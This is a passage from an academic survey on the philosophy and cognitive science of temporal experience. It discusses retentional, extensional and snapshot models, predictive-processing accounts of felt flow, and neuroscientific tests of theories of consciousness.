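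Co-consciousness also has no direction. If C is experienced together with D, then D is experienced together with C, so co-consciousness alone doesn't explain why C flows into D. Dainton therefore adds that every note has a directed flow built into it, as basic as its pitch or volume. Arstila, in *The Time of Experience and the Experience of Time*, objects that the flow that is supposed to explain the order is itself unexplained. He seems right about felt flow, although overlap offers a good account of how a stream of experience can be continuous.

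### Must a listener grasp succession all at once?

The main argument for retention starts from what Izchak Miller named the principle of simultaneous awareness, which holds that anyone who is aware of a succession must be aware of it at a single moment. The principle neatly accounts for the difference between an experience of succession and a succession of experiences. On this view, the listener hears C followed by D because a single awareness takes in both.

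The principle also has odd consequences if an experience's content is as brief as the experience. H. A. Prichard argued that people never really hear sounds, because hearing happens at a moment and every sound takes time. Retentionalists avoid this by holding that a momentary experience can have content that spans time. The psychologist William Stern had already rejected the principle in 1897. Wilhelm Wundt held that the parts of an experienced whole must exist simultaneously, and Stern replied, "As a whole, yes; as simultaneous, no." Phillips (2008), in *Perceiving Temporal Properties*, also argues that the principle is false and that it creates much of the puzzle about temporal experience.

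Stern's distinction is a good one. The listener must experience C and D together in some sense, but we need a further argument to show that "together" means "at the same time".

Extensionalists still have to deal with James's slogan. In *A Succession of Feelings, in and of Itself, is Not a Feeling of Succession*, which takes the slogan as its title, Hoerl distinguishes three arguments that people have used it to express. He notes that philosophers often use two of them, about unity and causation, against the extensional model. Husserl made the related objection that a mental act does not become an awareness of duration just by lasting. If a long experience consists of short ones that present no change, it is hard to see how adding them together could produce an experience of change.

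In *The Temporal Structure of Experience*, Phillips (2014) answers that stretches of experience are more basic than the instants within them. Suppose a batsman watches a ball travel down the pitch for half a second. At an instant in the middle, he is experiencing its motion, but only because that instant belongs to the longer experience. This blocks Husserl's objection, since the experience isn't made up of static pieces. But Phillips must then explain why half a second of experience forms a basic unit and half an hour does not.

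Philippe Chuard, who defends static snapshots, accepts the slogan but denies that people have experiences of succession at all. In his view, rapid snapshots with gradually changing contents, together with memories and an inability to detect small gaps, would seem just like experiences of succession. Critics reply that memories are much fainter than perceptions. The comparison with cinema doesn't help Chuard much, because viewers never experience the frames as stills. He needs static experiences to add up to apparent motion, but a film shows only that static pictures can cause an experience of motion.

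### Why C and D do not sound like a chord

If the listener still experiences C when D sounds, it seems she should hear a chord, or at least a D with a faint C behind it. This would be a serious problem if a retained C were a weakened sensation of C. Husserl saw that faintness cannot be what makes a note seem past, because people can hear a loud sound and a quiet one as simultaneous. He concluded that retention differs in kind from sensation. Dainton objects that Husserl simply stipulates that retentions have the features he needs. Dan Zahavi replies that Dainton also takes something as basic, namely co-consciousness, which is fair but doesn't make retention any clearer.

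Many recent retentionalists appeal to the difference between a representation and its content. A newspaper sentence can report a month-long strike without lasting a month. Similarly, an experience can represent C as earlier than D without containing anything that sounds like a lingering C. This avoids implying that we hear C and D as a chord, but it leaves open how hearing C as just past differs from merely knowing that it has just sounded.

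Perhaps the brain attaches a time marker to each content. Arstila argues that brain damage, which can remove the ability to recognise faces, should then sometimes remove or scramble the markers, but he knows of no such cases. Shaun Gallagher suggests instead that retention gives the current note its context, so that D sounds like a continuation of something, and that it does this without keeping fading images. Arstila points out that a snapshot theorist could agree. Mellor thought that seeing one event follow another requires some trace of the earlier perception, but that the trace need not be conscious.

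Retentionalists therefore need to explain how a retained C can differ enough from a sound that we don't hear C and D as a chord, without becoming hard to distinguish from an unconscious trace that affects how D sounds.

### Brain processing and the order of experience

Geoffrey Lee argues that for the listener to report that D followed C, or to use that fact in any other way, her brain must still have information about C when information about D arrives, so a later brain state must contain both. He concludes that temporal experiences depend on such states, and in *Temporal Experience and the Temporal Structure of Experience* (2014) he describes these experiences as "temporally unstructured atoms". An atom may last for a short while, but no part of it is itself an experience. Unlike Husserl, Lee thinks that C and D are both fully perceptual contents, with nothing memory-like about C.

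The argument shows that brains need traces of earlier events, but not that the experience occurs only once the traces have come together. An extensionalist can say that the listener hears C, then hears D, and uses the traces afterwards to report what she heard.

Chuard (2022), in *Visual Asynchrony & Temporally Extended Contents*, also thinks that Lee's view requires an awkward delay in how the brain processes information. A three-second ringtone might start on one note and end on another. If both notes first become conscious in a single experience at the end, the brain must take about three seconds longer to process the opening note than the closing one. Chuard doubts that brains delay information this selectively, and cites an experiment by Moutoussis and Zeki in which the brain seems to process motion more slowly than colour. The problem is smaller if the specious present lasts only a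 few hundred milliseconds. It also seems less serious for Husserl, because on his account the listener hears the opening note straight away and then retains it.

Lee and other retentionalists also agree with Dennett and Kinsbourne that the order of brain events need not match the order they represent. Michael Tye gives the example of the spoken sentence "The green flash is after the red flash", which mentions green first but represents red as earlier. Phillips answers that letters, novels and pictures are poor models for experience because, unlike experience, they have no temporal structure of their own. Film does have temporal structure, and within a scene its order usually matches that of the events it shows. But a spoken sentence also unfolds in time, and its order can differ from the order it represents, so unfolding in time is not enough to guarantee that the two orders match in experience.

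### Does experience inherit the order of events?

Phillips has a more direct reason to expect a match. He thinks when perception goes well, experience inherits the temporal structure of the events perceived. In an illusion, it has the structure the events appear to have. So if a listener seems to hear C before D, her experience of C comes before her experience of D.

Phillips asks us to watch a traffic light change from amber to red and consider which experience came first. Most people would immediately say the experience of amber. They can also say which of two knocks at the door gave them the longer experience, but they would reject the question of which of two experiences was itself redder. Phillips concludes that time is special because experience clearly has its own order and duration, although it has no colour of its own. If the order of experience differed from the apparent order of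 events, people would be systematically wrong about their own experience.

Tye would reply that people answer by attending to the lights, not to their experiences. Frischhut's *Diachronic Unity and Temporal Transparency* argues that an experience's duration can coherently differ from the duration it presents, and that Phillips's appeal to introspection does not rule this out. Prosser adds that Phillips generalizes too hastily from long intervals to short ones. Retentionalists agree that people experience breakfast before lunch, and probably amber before red if the lights change slowly. The dispute is about fractions of a second, where introspection is least reliable.

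Postdiction seems to count against inheritance. In the cutaneous rabbit, later taps change where someone feels the second one. Phillips could accept that experience lags behind the taps, but he prefers to say there is no independent fact about what the person feels just after the second tap. When more taps follow, that instant belongs to a different stretch of experience, so it can have a different character.

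In *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, Arstila (2023) objects that there should also be an earlier specious present that ends before the later stimuli arrive. In apparent motion, it would contain one flash and a blank screen, which would conflict with the movement in the next specious present. Phillips could deny that this earlier stretch counts as a separate experience once the second flash appears, but then what someone is experiencing now would depend partly on what happens next. Many people will find that harder to accept than a short delay.

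### How a snapshot could contain motion

Prosser agrees that static snapshots cannot account for how motion looks, but he thinks a snapshot need not be static. An object can be moving at an instant, even though this depends on where it is at other times. So an experience of a single instant could represent a ball as moving left at a certain speed. The brain needs time to work out the speed, but the result can be about one moment, like a speedometer reading.

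The waterfall illusion supports this idea. After someone watches a waterfall for a while, the rocks beside it seem to drift upwards without getting any higher. The usual explanation is that prolonged motion changes the baseline activity of motion-sensitive neurons, while other processes still register the rocks' positions correctly. So people can experience motion without experiencing an object in different places. Critics such as C. A. McKenna reply that the illusory drift lasts for some time, so it does not show that motion could be experienced in an instant.

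Sudden changes need a different explanation. If a light switches instantly from red to green, it is never in transition. Prosser suggests that the brain detects an abrupt change in the image, draws attention to that place, and uses a short-term store to compare the old colour with the new one. The viewer then experiences something like "a change has just occurred here". This would explain why people often miss large changes when the whole picture flickers, since the flicker produces abrupt changes everywhere.

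Arstila (2017), in *Temporal experiences without the specious present*, extends the approach to all experiences of change. He thinks separate mechanisms produce the impressions of motion, change, succession and causation, each with its own time limit. People can sense that something in a scene has changed without seeing what. They can also notice that two clicks are not simultaneous without being able to say which came first, which Arstila tentatively interprets as succession without an experienced order. He allows that hearing a melody may require working memory, so his mechanisms may explain how we see a ball move better than how we hear C, D and E as a melody.

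He also uses an experiment by Vincent Di Lollo to argue against extended contents. People saw 24 dots on a five-by-five grid and had to find the empty place. Twelve dots appeared for 10 to 200 ms, then a blank screen for 10 ms, then the other twelve dots for 10 ms. People made almost no errors when the first group lasted 80 ms or less, but did much worse when it lasted longer. At 120 ms, almost 80 per cent of their errors involved places where dots from the first group had been.

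Arstila argues that if the specious present retained events after they ended, it should have retained the first group equally well each time, because the gap never changed. The result is strong evidence against lingering images but weaker evidence against retention, because the task required people to combine both groups into one picture. In a specious present, the first group would appear as earlier, which might not help anyone find the empty place.

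### Is extended content necessary or sufficient?

In his 2023 paper, Arstila argues that an experience of change does not require a specious present, because C could affect how D sounds without remaining in consciousness. If a snapshot theory like this is even possible, the experience of succession does not by itself prove that contents are extended in time.

He also argues that extended content is not sufficient. Two sounds 50 ms apart, coming from different places, usually seem successive, but a sound and a flash 50 ms apart usually seem simultaneous, though both pairs easily fit inside a specious present. Similarly, when one moving object hits another, people see the collision make the second object move if the movement starts within about 67 ms. With a delay of 100 to 133 ms, they report this only about half the time. Arstila infers that something other than the arrangement of contents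 in the specious present must produce these impressions.

The examples show that two events can fit inside the specious present without seeming successive. But the 50 ms gap is in clock time. If the sound and the flash seem simultaneous, a specious-present theorist can say that they occupy the same position in experienced time, so they are arranged differently in experience from the two sounds. Arstila replies that a single specious present covers all the stimuli in both cases, but that doesn't settle how the events are arranged within it.

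His more damaging argument starts from the premise that something in the brain must determine whether two events seem successive. If that process uses conscious contents as its input, the listener should hear C and D first and experience the succession slightly later, but it doesn't seem that way. Arstila estimates that the processing behind visual motion takes at least 50 ms, long enough for people to notice a delay. If the process uses unconscious information instead, there is no delay, but then the specious present is its result and does not help to produce it.

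A defender of the specious present can accept that. "She experiences C and D together, in that order" would then describe the experience, and a theory of the brain would have to explain how it comes about. This position is reasonable, but it means that the specious present does not explain why people experience change.

### What each model needs from the brain

Prosser suspects that the models describe the same information processing and differ only over which stages count as conscious. If so, we could not use brain recordings or introspection to decide between them, and he suggests that the dispute may have no answer. He compares it to asking exactly when a large organisation such as the BBC has received a piece of news. But a theory that says which physical states are conscious could still distinguish the models, because each has different requirements for those states.

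Of the three models, the snapshot model requires the least of the brain. Each brief brain state must be enough for an experience, and earlier notes need only leave traces that influence later states. Prosser's and Arstila's versions also need mechanisms that can signal motion or change at a single moment, and the visual system clearly has some of these.

On the retentional model, a brief brain state must carry information about C and D at once. It must also distinguish C-then-D from D-then-C and from a chord, and on Husserl's version it must preserve the nesting too. The directed grid that Comolatti and colleagues propose is a candidate for such a state, since all its units exist together. The state must represent the order of the notes for the listener, or have a structure that accounts for that order. It isn't enough that scientists can work out the order from the state.

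The extensional model needs a physical process that spans the notes and whose parts form a unit. Georg Northoff has proposed that slow waves of cortical activity could link stimuli arriving at different times. A slow wave alone would not be enough, because many processes in the body last half a second without producing an experience of a melody. On Phillips's version, the experience also can't depend only on the state of the brain at an instant. Two listeners whose brains were in exactly the same state while D sounded could have different experiences because of what came before or was about to follow.

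## Prediction and estimation as sources of felt time

Engineers often build systems whose current state carries information about several moments, which is the retentional model's main requirement. A radar system, for example, keeps an estimate of where an aircraft is, corrects it with each new echo and predicts where the aircraft will be at the next one. It can also correct its earlier estimates. Rick Grush has proposed that the brain does something similar when it perceives movement. Other theorists have tried to explain the felt flow itself by the way such estimates keep changing.

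### Estimating a short stretch of time

The simplest tracker stores only the object's current position. As the object moves, the stored value changes, so the tracker represents succession only by going through a succession of states. Grush (2005), in *Internal models and the construction of time*, argues that a model need not and should not use time to represent time in this way. James's slogan suggests one reason to agree, since estimating one position after another does not in itself produce an estimate of the whole sequence. In Grush's trajectory estimation model, the brain instead maintains an estimate of the trajectory over a short interval, including the recent past and the near future.

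Let x̂(a|d) stand for the estimate of an object's position at time a that the brain makes at time d. At time t, the brain carries out three operations:

- Filtering produces x̂(t|t), the estimate of the current position, by combining the latest signal with what the brain already expected.
- Smoothing produces x̂(t−j|t), a revised estimate of the position j steps ago, by using signals that arrived after that moment.
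- Prediction produces x̂(t+k|t), an estimate of the position k steps ahead, before any signal about it has arrived.

The trajectory estimate is the ordered series x̂(t−j|t), …, x̂(t|t), …, x̂(t+k|t). These estimates all exist at time t but are about different times, which makes this a retentional model.

Wiese (2017), in *Predictive Processing and the Phenomenology of Time Consciousness*, explains why Grush puts the length of the series at about 200 ms. Grush takes colour phi to suggest that perception reaches back about 100 ms. People also tend to judge that a moving object vanished slightly further along its path than it did, and Grush takes this to show that perception reaches about as far ahead.

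Suppose that a dot is moving to the right, that the brain updates its estimates every 50 ms, and that it expects the dot to move 10 mm between updates. At step 1 it puts the dot at 10 mm, so it predicts 20 mm for step 2. The signal at step 2 then puts the dot at 28 mm. If the prediction and the signal are equally reliable, the brain should settle halfway between them:

x̂(2|2) = 20 + ½ × (28 − 20) = 24 mm

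The dot is now 4 mm further on than predicted. It may have moved unusually far since step 1, or it may already have been further along at step 1 than the brain thought. If these explanations are equally good, half of the 4 mm belongs to the earlier position:

x̂(1|2) = 10 + ½ × (24 − 20) = 12 mm

The prediction for step 3 rises to 34 mm. If the signal at step 3 then puts the dot at only 26 mm, the same calculation pulls all the estimates back:

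| | Position at step 1 | at step 2 | at step 3 | at step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates made at step 1 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 30 mm | 40 mm |
| Estimates made at step 2 | 12 mm | 24 mm | 34 mm | 44 mm |
| Estimates made at step 3 | 11 mm | 22 mm | 30 mm | 40 mm |

The halves are correct if the unpredictable part of the dot's movement has a variance of 16 mm² per step, the noise in the signal has a variance of 32 mm², and the estimator has run long enough to settle. The current estimate then has a variance of 16 mm², and the prediction for the next step has a variance of 16 + 16 = 32 mm², the same as the signal noise. If the signal were noisier, the brain should rely more on its prediction.

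The estimate for step 1 changes from 10 to 12 to 11 mm, even though no new signal about step 1 arrives. The cutaneous rabbit has the same pattern. In the model, revised estimates are more accurate on average, which explains why a brain would revise them this way.

The model doesn't settle whether the revision is Orwellian or Stalinesque, because its arithmetic is the same in both cases. If every estimate becomes conscious, the person experiences the dot at 24 mm at step 2, then at step 3 experiences it as having been at 22 mm at that same earlier moment. If the brain waits until it has smoothed the estimate, only the 22 mm estimate becomes conscious.

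Grush later restricted the model to small timescales. He thinks that within a few hundred milliseconds, people experience events only as earlier than, later than or simultaneous with one another, and that they experience events as past, present or future only at larger scales. So on his account, the trajectory estimate could explain a specious present, but it contains no centred now and nothing that becomes past.

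### Husserl's terms in a generative model

Active inference is a broader theory of perception and action, in which an organism tries to keep its sensory signals close to what it expects. It does this with a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden causes in the world produce those signals. For example, a listener's brain has to infer from the sound which key a pianist has pressed.

The brain's task is to keep a quantity called variational free energy low:

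F = D[Q(s) ‖ P(s|o)] − ln P(o)

Here o is the sensory signal, s is the hidden state of the world, and Q(s) is the brain's current belief about that state. D measures how far this belief is from the ideal one, P(s|o), and −ln P(o) measures how surprising the signal is. Perception reduces the first term by improving the belief, while action reduces the second by bringing about signals the organism expects.

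Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Husserlian phenomenology onto active inference*, match the parts of such a model to Husserl's terms:

| Symbol | Role in the model | Husserl's counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| o | sensory observations | "hyletic data", raw material that limits what someone can experience but that they do not experience directly |
| s | hidden states that the system infers | the perceptual experience |
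| A | how probable each observation is in each state | background knowledge left by earlier experience |
| B | how probable each state is after each other state | background knowledge, including how things usually continue |
| F | mismatch between the model and the signals | how far events fulfil or frustrate a protention |

Each new observation updates s immediately, while A and B change more slowly as the system learns. Albarracin and colleagues give the example of someone who walks around an oak tree and finds spray paint on the back. The paint frustrates a protention, and the surprise becomes part of the person's background knowledge, so they expect the paint next time.

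Retention and protention have no symbols of their own. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that protention could be the prediction that the brain compares with the incoming signal. Alternatively, both could lie in the operation of B, which uses what has just happened to estimate what comes next. They call the mapping a first sketch and leave it to later work to choose between these options.

Bogotá and Djebbara (2023), in *Time-consciousness in computational phenomenology*, give each belief two time indices, one for the clock time at which the system holds it and one for the time that it is about. They then examine the standard rule for updating a belief about time τ, which in simplified notation is:

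s(τ) = σ[ln B(τ−1)s(τ−1) + ln B(τ)·s(τ+1) + ln A·o(τ)]

The first term carries forward the belief about the previous state, the second carries back the belief about the next state, and the third brings in the current signal. Bogotá and Djebbara connect these terms with retention, protention and primal impression, respectively. The function σ turns the result into probabilities that add up to one. Because adding the logarithms of quantities amounts to multiplying the quantities themselves, the rule in effect multiplies three sources of evidence.

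Suppose a listener can't tell whether a muffled note was D or E. The tune so far makes D four times as likely, but the sound favours E by 7 to 3, so the combined odds are 12 to 7 for D, or about 63 per cent. If the next note is one that follows E three times as often as it follows D, smoothing, applied here to notes instead of positions, changes the odds to 21 to 12 for E, or about 64 per cent.

The correspondence with Husserl is loose. Albarracin and colleagues treat the observation as raw material that nobody experiences directly, while in Bogotá and Djebbara's own equation for the present moment, the observed term is retention. *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference* (2024) relates retention and primal impression to the way all past knowledge shapes beliefs about the present, which is much broader than what Husserl meant. Years of hearing pianos affect how a note sounds, but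 the listener does not experience those years as having just passed.

Albarracin and colleagues also point out that this kind of modelling leaves open whether the model describes real processes in people or is only a useful description of their experience. If it is only a description, it could specify precisely what retention does without explaining why anyone has it.

### Distrusting the present

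The philosopher Jakob Hohwy and his colleagues Paton and Palmer use prediction to explain the felt flow of time. They reason that the world keeps changing, so a brain that has learned this should expect its current best interpretation to go out of date soon, even if the sensory signals have stayed the same. It should therefore give that interpretation less and less weight and get ready to replace it. They call this distrusting the present and think it produces the sense of flow.

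Their evidence includes pictures that people can see in two ways, such as the Necker cube, a line drawing in which either of two squares can look like the front of the cube. The drawing stays the same, but after a few seconds the cube seems to flip. On their account, support for one interpretation fades until the other takes over. They think the same process explains why people feel "pushed forwards on a rolling crest" of time.

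This account explains well why time still seems to flow in silence. Someone listening to *4′33″* can feel time flowing when almost nothing is happening, which is hard to explain if the flow comes only from changes in the signals. If the brain always expects change, it is still under pressure to move on.

The Necker cube is a less convincing model of flow than it first seems, because time doesn't appear to stand still for three seconds and then jump when the cube flips. Hohwy and his colleagues would do better to say that flow comes from the gradual loss of support between flips, which could be continuous. But the person doesn't notice that loss, and the cube looks just as solid as before until it flips. We would then need to know why an unnoticed loss of support should feel like time passing.

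Montemayor and Wittmann (2022), in *The Illusions of Time Passage*, object that passage does not feel like uncertainty. But a mechanism need not resemble the experience it produces. Seeing an edge doesn't feel like comparing levels of brightness, though that is roughly how the visual system finds one. A better objection is that distrust explains only part of the flow. It explains why a new estimate should replace the current one, but not why the listener to Beethoven's Fifth also experiences the Gs as slipping away. For that, she has to retain them as past, which also requires something like a trajectory estimate or Husserl's nested retentions.

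In *Distrusting the policy*, Parvizi-Wayne attributes the felt flow of time to action rather than perception. In active inference, organisms choose among "policies", or possible courses of action. He argues that this selection fits the experience of passage better than perceptual inference does. One attraction of this view is that people usually feel time passing while they are doing something. But time also seems to pass for someone lying still and listening to the rain, so he would have to count this as a policy too.

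### How one note runs into the next

Wiese leaves the question of flow to Hohwy and his colleagues and extends Grush's model to explain two other features, endurance and continuity. Listeners experience endurance when a soprano holds a high C and they hear it as a single note that has been going on for a while. They experience continuity when a flautist plays legato and each note runs smoothly into the next.

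The held note lasts longer than Grush's 200 ms. Grush distinguishes what a listener perceives within that interval from a more conceptual awareness of the longer whole. Wiese asks how these two kinds of awareness could combine, since the audience hears a single note rather than a perceived part attached to a remembered part.

His answer is that the brain tracks features at several speeds simultaneously. He builds on a model by Stefan Kiebel and colleagues, in which a slowly changing system controls a faster one and together they generate and recognise artificial birdsong. In a flute phrase, pitch changes quickly while timbre stays the same:

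- Slow level: one estimate of timbre, covering both notes
- Fast level: an estimate of the first pitch, then an estimate of the second

Each note consists of its own pitch and the shared timbre, so the two notes have a part in common. Wiese thinks this is why they seem to run together. He says that smoothing, in the technical sense, does not explain why the phrase feels smooth, because Grush's estimates already use smoothing.

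The proposal explains endurance better than continuity. When a flautist plays the same phrase staccato, the timbre is the same but the notes sound separate. Wiese can reply, correctly, that the silences interrupt the timbre, but then the absence of gaps may explain most of the continuity. He also cites evidence that brain areas involved in planning movement respond to rhythm and to emotion in voices. He says only that this is consistent with his model, since it is unclear whether activity in those areas accompanies conscious perception.

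In *Can the predictive mind represent time?*, Bogotá (2023) argues that Grush, Hohwy and Wiese are closer to Husserl's teacher Franz Brentano than to Husserl. Brentano thought that the imagination adds a representation of the last note, marked as past, to the perception of the current one. Husserl objected that this would remove the difference between hearing a melody and imagining one. Bogotá adds that separate representations of a note as present, as just past and as further past do not obviously add up to a continuous flow.

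Husserl's objection is about acts of imagining that a person carries out, and an estimate in the brain need not be such an act. The objection applies only if these theorists also take perception to be a kind of imagining, as Bogotá thinks they do. The worry about separate representations isn't decisive either, since estimators can also update continuously instead of in steps. But continuous updating only produces a smoothly changing estimate, which is different from an estimate that something is smoothly slipping away.

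### Passage as a biological process

Montemayor and Wittmann accept that predictive processes generate the experience of passage, but deny that the experience is an illusion. They argue that an illusion misrepresents a particular stimulus. Anyone can measure the lines in a visual illusion, and someone who thinks an hour lasted thirty minutes can check a clock. But no particular stimulus corresponds to passage, and no instrument could show that someone had perceived it wrongly.

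Montemayor and Wittmann argue that the experience of time's passage is based in how a living body regulates itself and prepares to act. In their example, a person feels an itch, anticipates scratching it, scratches and feels relief, all within about two seconds, and experiences this as one unfolding whole. They conclude that passage is real at the scale of organisms, much as three-dimensional space is real at the human scale whatever physics finds at other scales. They remain neutral between the A-theory and the B-theory.

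Passage has no dedicated stimulus, but someone who thinks the experience of it is an illusion can still say that the experience would be accurate if which time is present really changed. Having real biological causes doesn't guarantee that the experience is accurate, because hallucinations have such causes too. A B-theorist could agree that organisms anticipate, act and remember in that order, since this gives the process a direction but not passage in Prosser's sense. Montemayor and Wittmann make a good case that the experience has real causes and is useful, but neither point shows that time passes in the sense that A-theorists and B-theorists dispute.

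### Self-modelling and the width of the now

Bellingrath (2024), in *The emergence of subjective temporality*, uses active inference to explain how long the present seems. In his "self-simulational" theory, a moment of physical time has no felt duration, so the brain cannot get one from its signals. It must produce one by inferring, at a single moment, what has just happened and what is about to happen. Bellingrath proposes that the brain does this by simulating itself, because in ordinary waking life a self always seems to be there as time passes.

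He cites several links between timing and the sense of one's own body. People who count their heartbeats more accurately also reproduce durations better, and the size of the brain's response to each heartbeat correlates with how long people judge an interval to be. The insula, a region of the cortex that helps monitor the body, is active both when people judge time and when they process information about themselves.

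These findings suggest that the brain uses bodily signals to judge time, but they don't show that a self-model gives the specious present its duration. The brain might simply use the heartbeat as a clock, and Grush's estimator infers where a dot was and where it will be without representing itself.

Bellingrath also assumes that judging a period to have been shorter makes it feel as if it passed faster. That may be right about speed, but it does not explain the felt flow. An evening of music can seem to have gone quickly even though each bar seemed to pass just as it would on any other evening.

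### What the evidence can decide

Bellingrath tested his theory in a simulation. The simulated system reproduced intentional binding, in which people judge the interval between a voluntary action and its effect to be shorter than it was. It also reproduced changes in felt time that people report from deep meditation. This shows that the theory can accommodate known effects. The simulation would be stronger evidence for the theory if it had predicted an effect that nobody had yet looked for, or one that rival theories rule out.

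Hohwy and his colleagues suggest that felt flow may differ along the autism spectrum. They rely partly on binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different picture and experience alternates between them. If autistic people distrusted the present to a different degree, their rate of switching might differ too. Results conflict. In 2013, Robertson and colleagues reported slower switching in autism, while Said and colleagues reported normal switching. Even if the rate did reliably differ, the researchers would still have to show that felt flow differed with it.

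*Embodied Neuropsychodynamics of the Relational Self Across Space and Time* (2026) extends the framework by connecting predictive models of the self with the specious present, but it is a narrative review, not an experiment.

A direct test would have to separate flow from judgements of duration. Experimenters could show everyone the same unchanging scene but teach some participants to expect a change at any moment and others to expect none. If distrust of the present produces flow, the first group should report a stronger flow even when both groups estimate the same duration. The experimenters could test Parvizi-Wayne's alternative by keeping the expected changes the same and varying how many actions the participants had to choose between. The reports would be the weak point, because people find it much easier to say how long something took than how strongly it flowed.

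### Estimators that feel nothing

Someone could work through the dot example with pencil and paper, replacing each estimate with the next, without anything feeling time pass. This objection is weak by itself because a similar one applies to any theory of consciousness. A harder question for these theories is whether a creature could have experiences, each with the content of one trajectory estimate, and still lack any sense of flow. Such a creature would experience the dot moving from 12 to 24 mm at step 2, and from 11 through 22 to 30 mm at step 3.

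It seems that a system could update its estimates without representing the change from one to the next. The current position at step 2 becomes the previous position at step 3, but this shift happens between the two estimates, and neither represents it. An engineer could add a record of the previous estimate to each new one, which would be close to Husserl's nesting. But the explanation of flow would then depend on the nesting, which ordinary updating does not require.

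Unconscious estimators are a stronger objection to these theories because they actually exist. Bogotá and Djebbara acknowledge that their analysis applies in principle to any hidden Markov model with a similar updating rule. Programmers have long used these standard statistical models for tasks such as speech recognition, and few people think that such programs feel time passing. Montemayor and Wittmann make the same point against Hohwy and his colleagues, using the example of machine-learning algorithms, which constantly produce new hypotheses.

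The brain can register the order of events even when the person cannot report it. Montemayor and Wittmann mention a proposal that this fine-grained unconscious processing creates the feeling of continuous passage. But it is still unclear why unconscious processing should produce such a feeling.

Defenders can add a condition that unconscious estimators fail to meet. *Conscious active inference I* (2025) distinguishes conscious agents by their ability to consider possible futures as they continually adjust their beliefs and behaviour. But chess programs also compare possible futures, so this condition either needs to be stricter or implies that consciousness is surprisingly common. Montemayor and Wittmann require homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions stable. This excludes chess programs, but Montemayor and Wittmann also cite Longo's view that even single cells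 need forms of retention and protention when they search for food. If so, a cell has homeostasis and a simple version of the temporal structure, but whether the cell feels anything would still be unclear.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reach a similar conclusion about a related proposal, which appeals to the limits on what a creature can predict from inside the world. They think these limits may well partly explain why things seem to us as they do, but probably not fully. The same seems true of estimation. Unconscious estimators are strong evidence that updating alone does not produce felt flow, but they are not evidence against the more modest claim that, in a creature that is already conscious, estimation determines which events it experiences together and in what order.

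## Brain rhythms, global broadcast and the length of the conscious moment

Grush based his estimate that people experience about 200 ms at once on particular illusions. The mathematics of estimation doesn't determine this length, since an engineer could build the same kind of estimator to cover two seconds. Theories that identify consciousness with a specific brain process should be able to predict the length, because brain processes take a measurable time. Kent and Wittmann argue that the times these theories give are too short. They distinguish functional moments, unconscious units of processing that last up to about 300 ms, from the experienced moment, which lasts one to three seconds and joins several functional moments together. In their view, most leading theories of consciousness explain only functional moments.

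### When an experience starts and how long it lasts

A figure of 300 ms could be the delay before an experience begins, its duration, or the span of time a person experiences at once. When a church bell rings for ten seconds, a listener might start to hear it after 0.2 seconds and keep hearing it for ten, but at any moment experience only the last second or so as present.

Many of the short figures that Kent and Wittmann criticise are delays between a stimulus and the experience of it, not durations of the experience. They cite a review of eight theories, according to which several of the best known deal with roughly the first 100 to 300 ms after a stimulus. A theory can place the start of an experience 200 ms after the stimulus and still allow a specious present of three seconds. Their criticism is stronger against integrated information theory, because its founder, Giulio Tononi, has described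 each experience itself as "encompassing a hundred milliseconds or so". In an early version of the theory, he had allowed a single conscious moment to last up to two or three seconds.

Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once, such as those for memory, speech and planning. In Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux's version, this happens through "ignition", a sudden surge of activity that links the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, with other areas. They think that processing in the first 200 to 300 ms after a stimulus, before ignition, is unconscious. They are less definite about what follows, but suggest that the stream of consciousness may be a series of slow, briefly stable brain states.

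The theory can accommodate longer experiences. *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* describes the workspace in psychologist Bernard Baars's original theory as a fleeting memory that holds conscious contents for a few seconds. Kent and Wittmann themselves mention recordings in which activity continued for 1,500 ms after ignition, and ask what the person was experiencing then.

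Recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme proposed, holds that consciousness doesn't require the prefrontal cortex. Signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, and the person becomes conscious of their content when later areas send signals back to earlier ones. The content presumably stays conscious as long as this exchange continues, so again the short figure limits only when the experience can start.

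Kent and Wittmann are more convincing when they say that these theories don't explain how "Hey" and "Jude" come together in one experience. If the workspace broadcasts "Hey" and then "Jude", the listener has two experiences in a row, which is the problem James raised. The workspace could instead broadcast "Hey, then Jude" as a single content, but another process would have to assemble it first, and a trajectory estimate could do this. Global broadcast would then explain why the listener is conscious of the phrase, and estimation would explain why the phrase covers a stretch of time.

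### The two theories put to a test

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested how long the brain continues to represent something that a person keeps seeing. The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agreed beforehand on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

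The study had 256 participants. The researchers scanned 120 with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and 102 with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Participants saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each and watched for a few specified targets. Functional MRI is too slow to follow events within a second, so the timing test relied on MEG and the electrodes.

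The theories made different predictions about a face that stays on the screen for 1.5 seconds:

- **Integrated information theory:** areas towards the back of the cortex actively maintain information about the face for the whole time the person sees it.
- **Global workspace theory:** the prefrontal cortex ignites 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after the face appears, then goes quiet while the brain stores the content in a latent form, and ignites again when a blank screen replaces the face.

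Under the second prediction, a person could still see the face continuously between the two ignitions, even though the updates themselves were brief.

In the back of the cortex, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that lasted as long as the picture was shown. Thirteen of these responded selectively to a category, mostly faces. Information about the picture's category and which object it showed also lasted. Integrated information theory therefore passed the timing test under the agreed rules. However, information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second, although participants presumably still saw which way it pointed.

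In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of ignitions. Poor sensitivity is unlikely to explain this, because the same analysis detected responses to both the start and the end of a picture at ten electrodes in visual areas. The MEG data did not clearly support either theory's timing prediction.

Integrated information theory failed a different test. It predicted that early visual areas would stay synchronised with areas that recognise faces and objects for as long as the picture was visible, but the researchers found only brief synchrony. This result is less secure because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas. Global workspace theory also failed the agreed test of synchrony between the prefrontal cortex and the recognition areas, although a further analysis using a different measure found brief links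 at about the right time.

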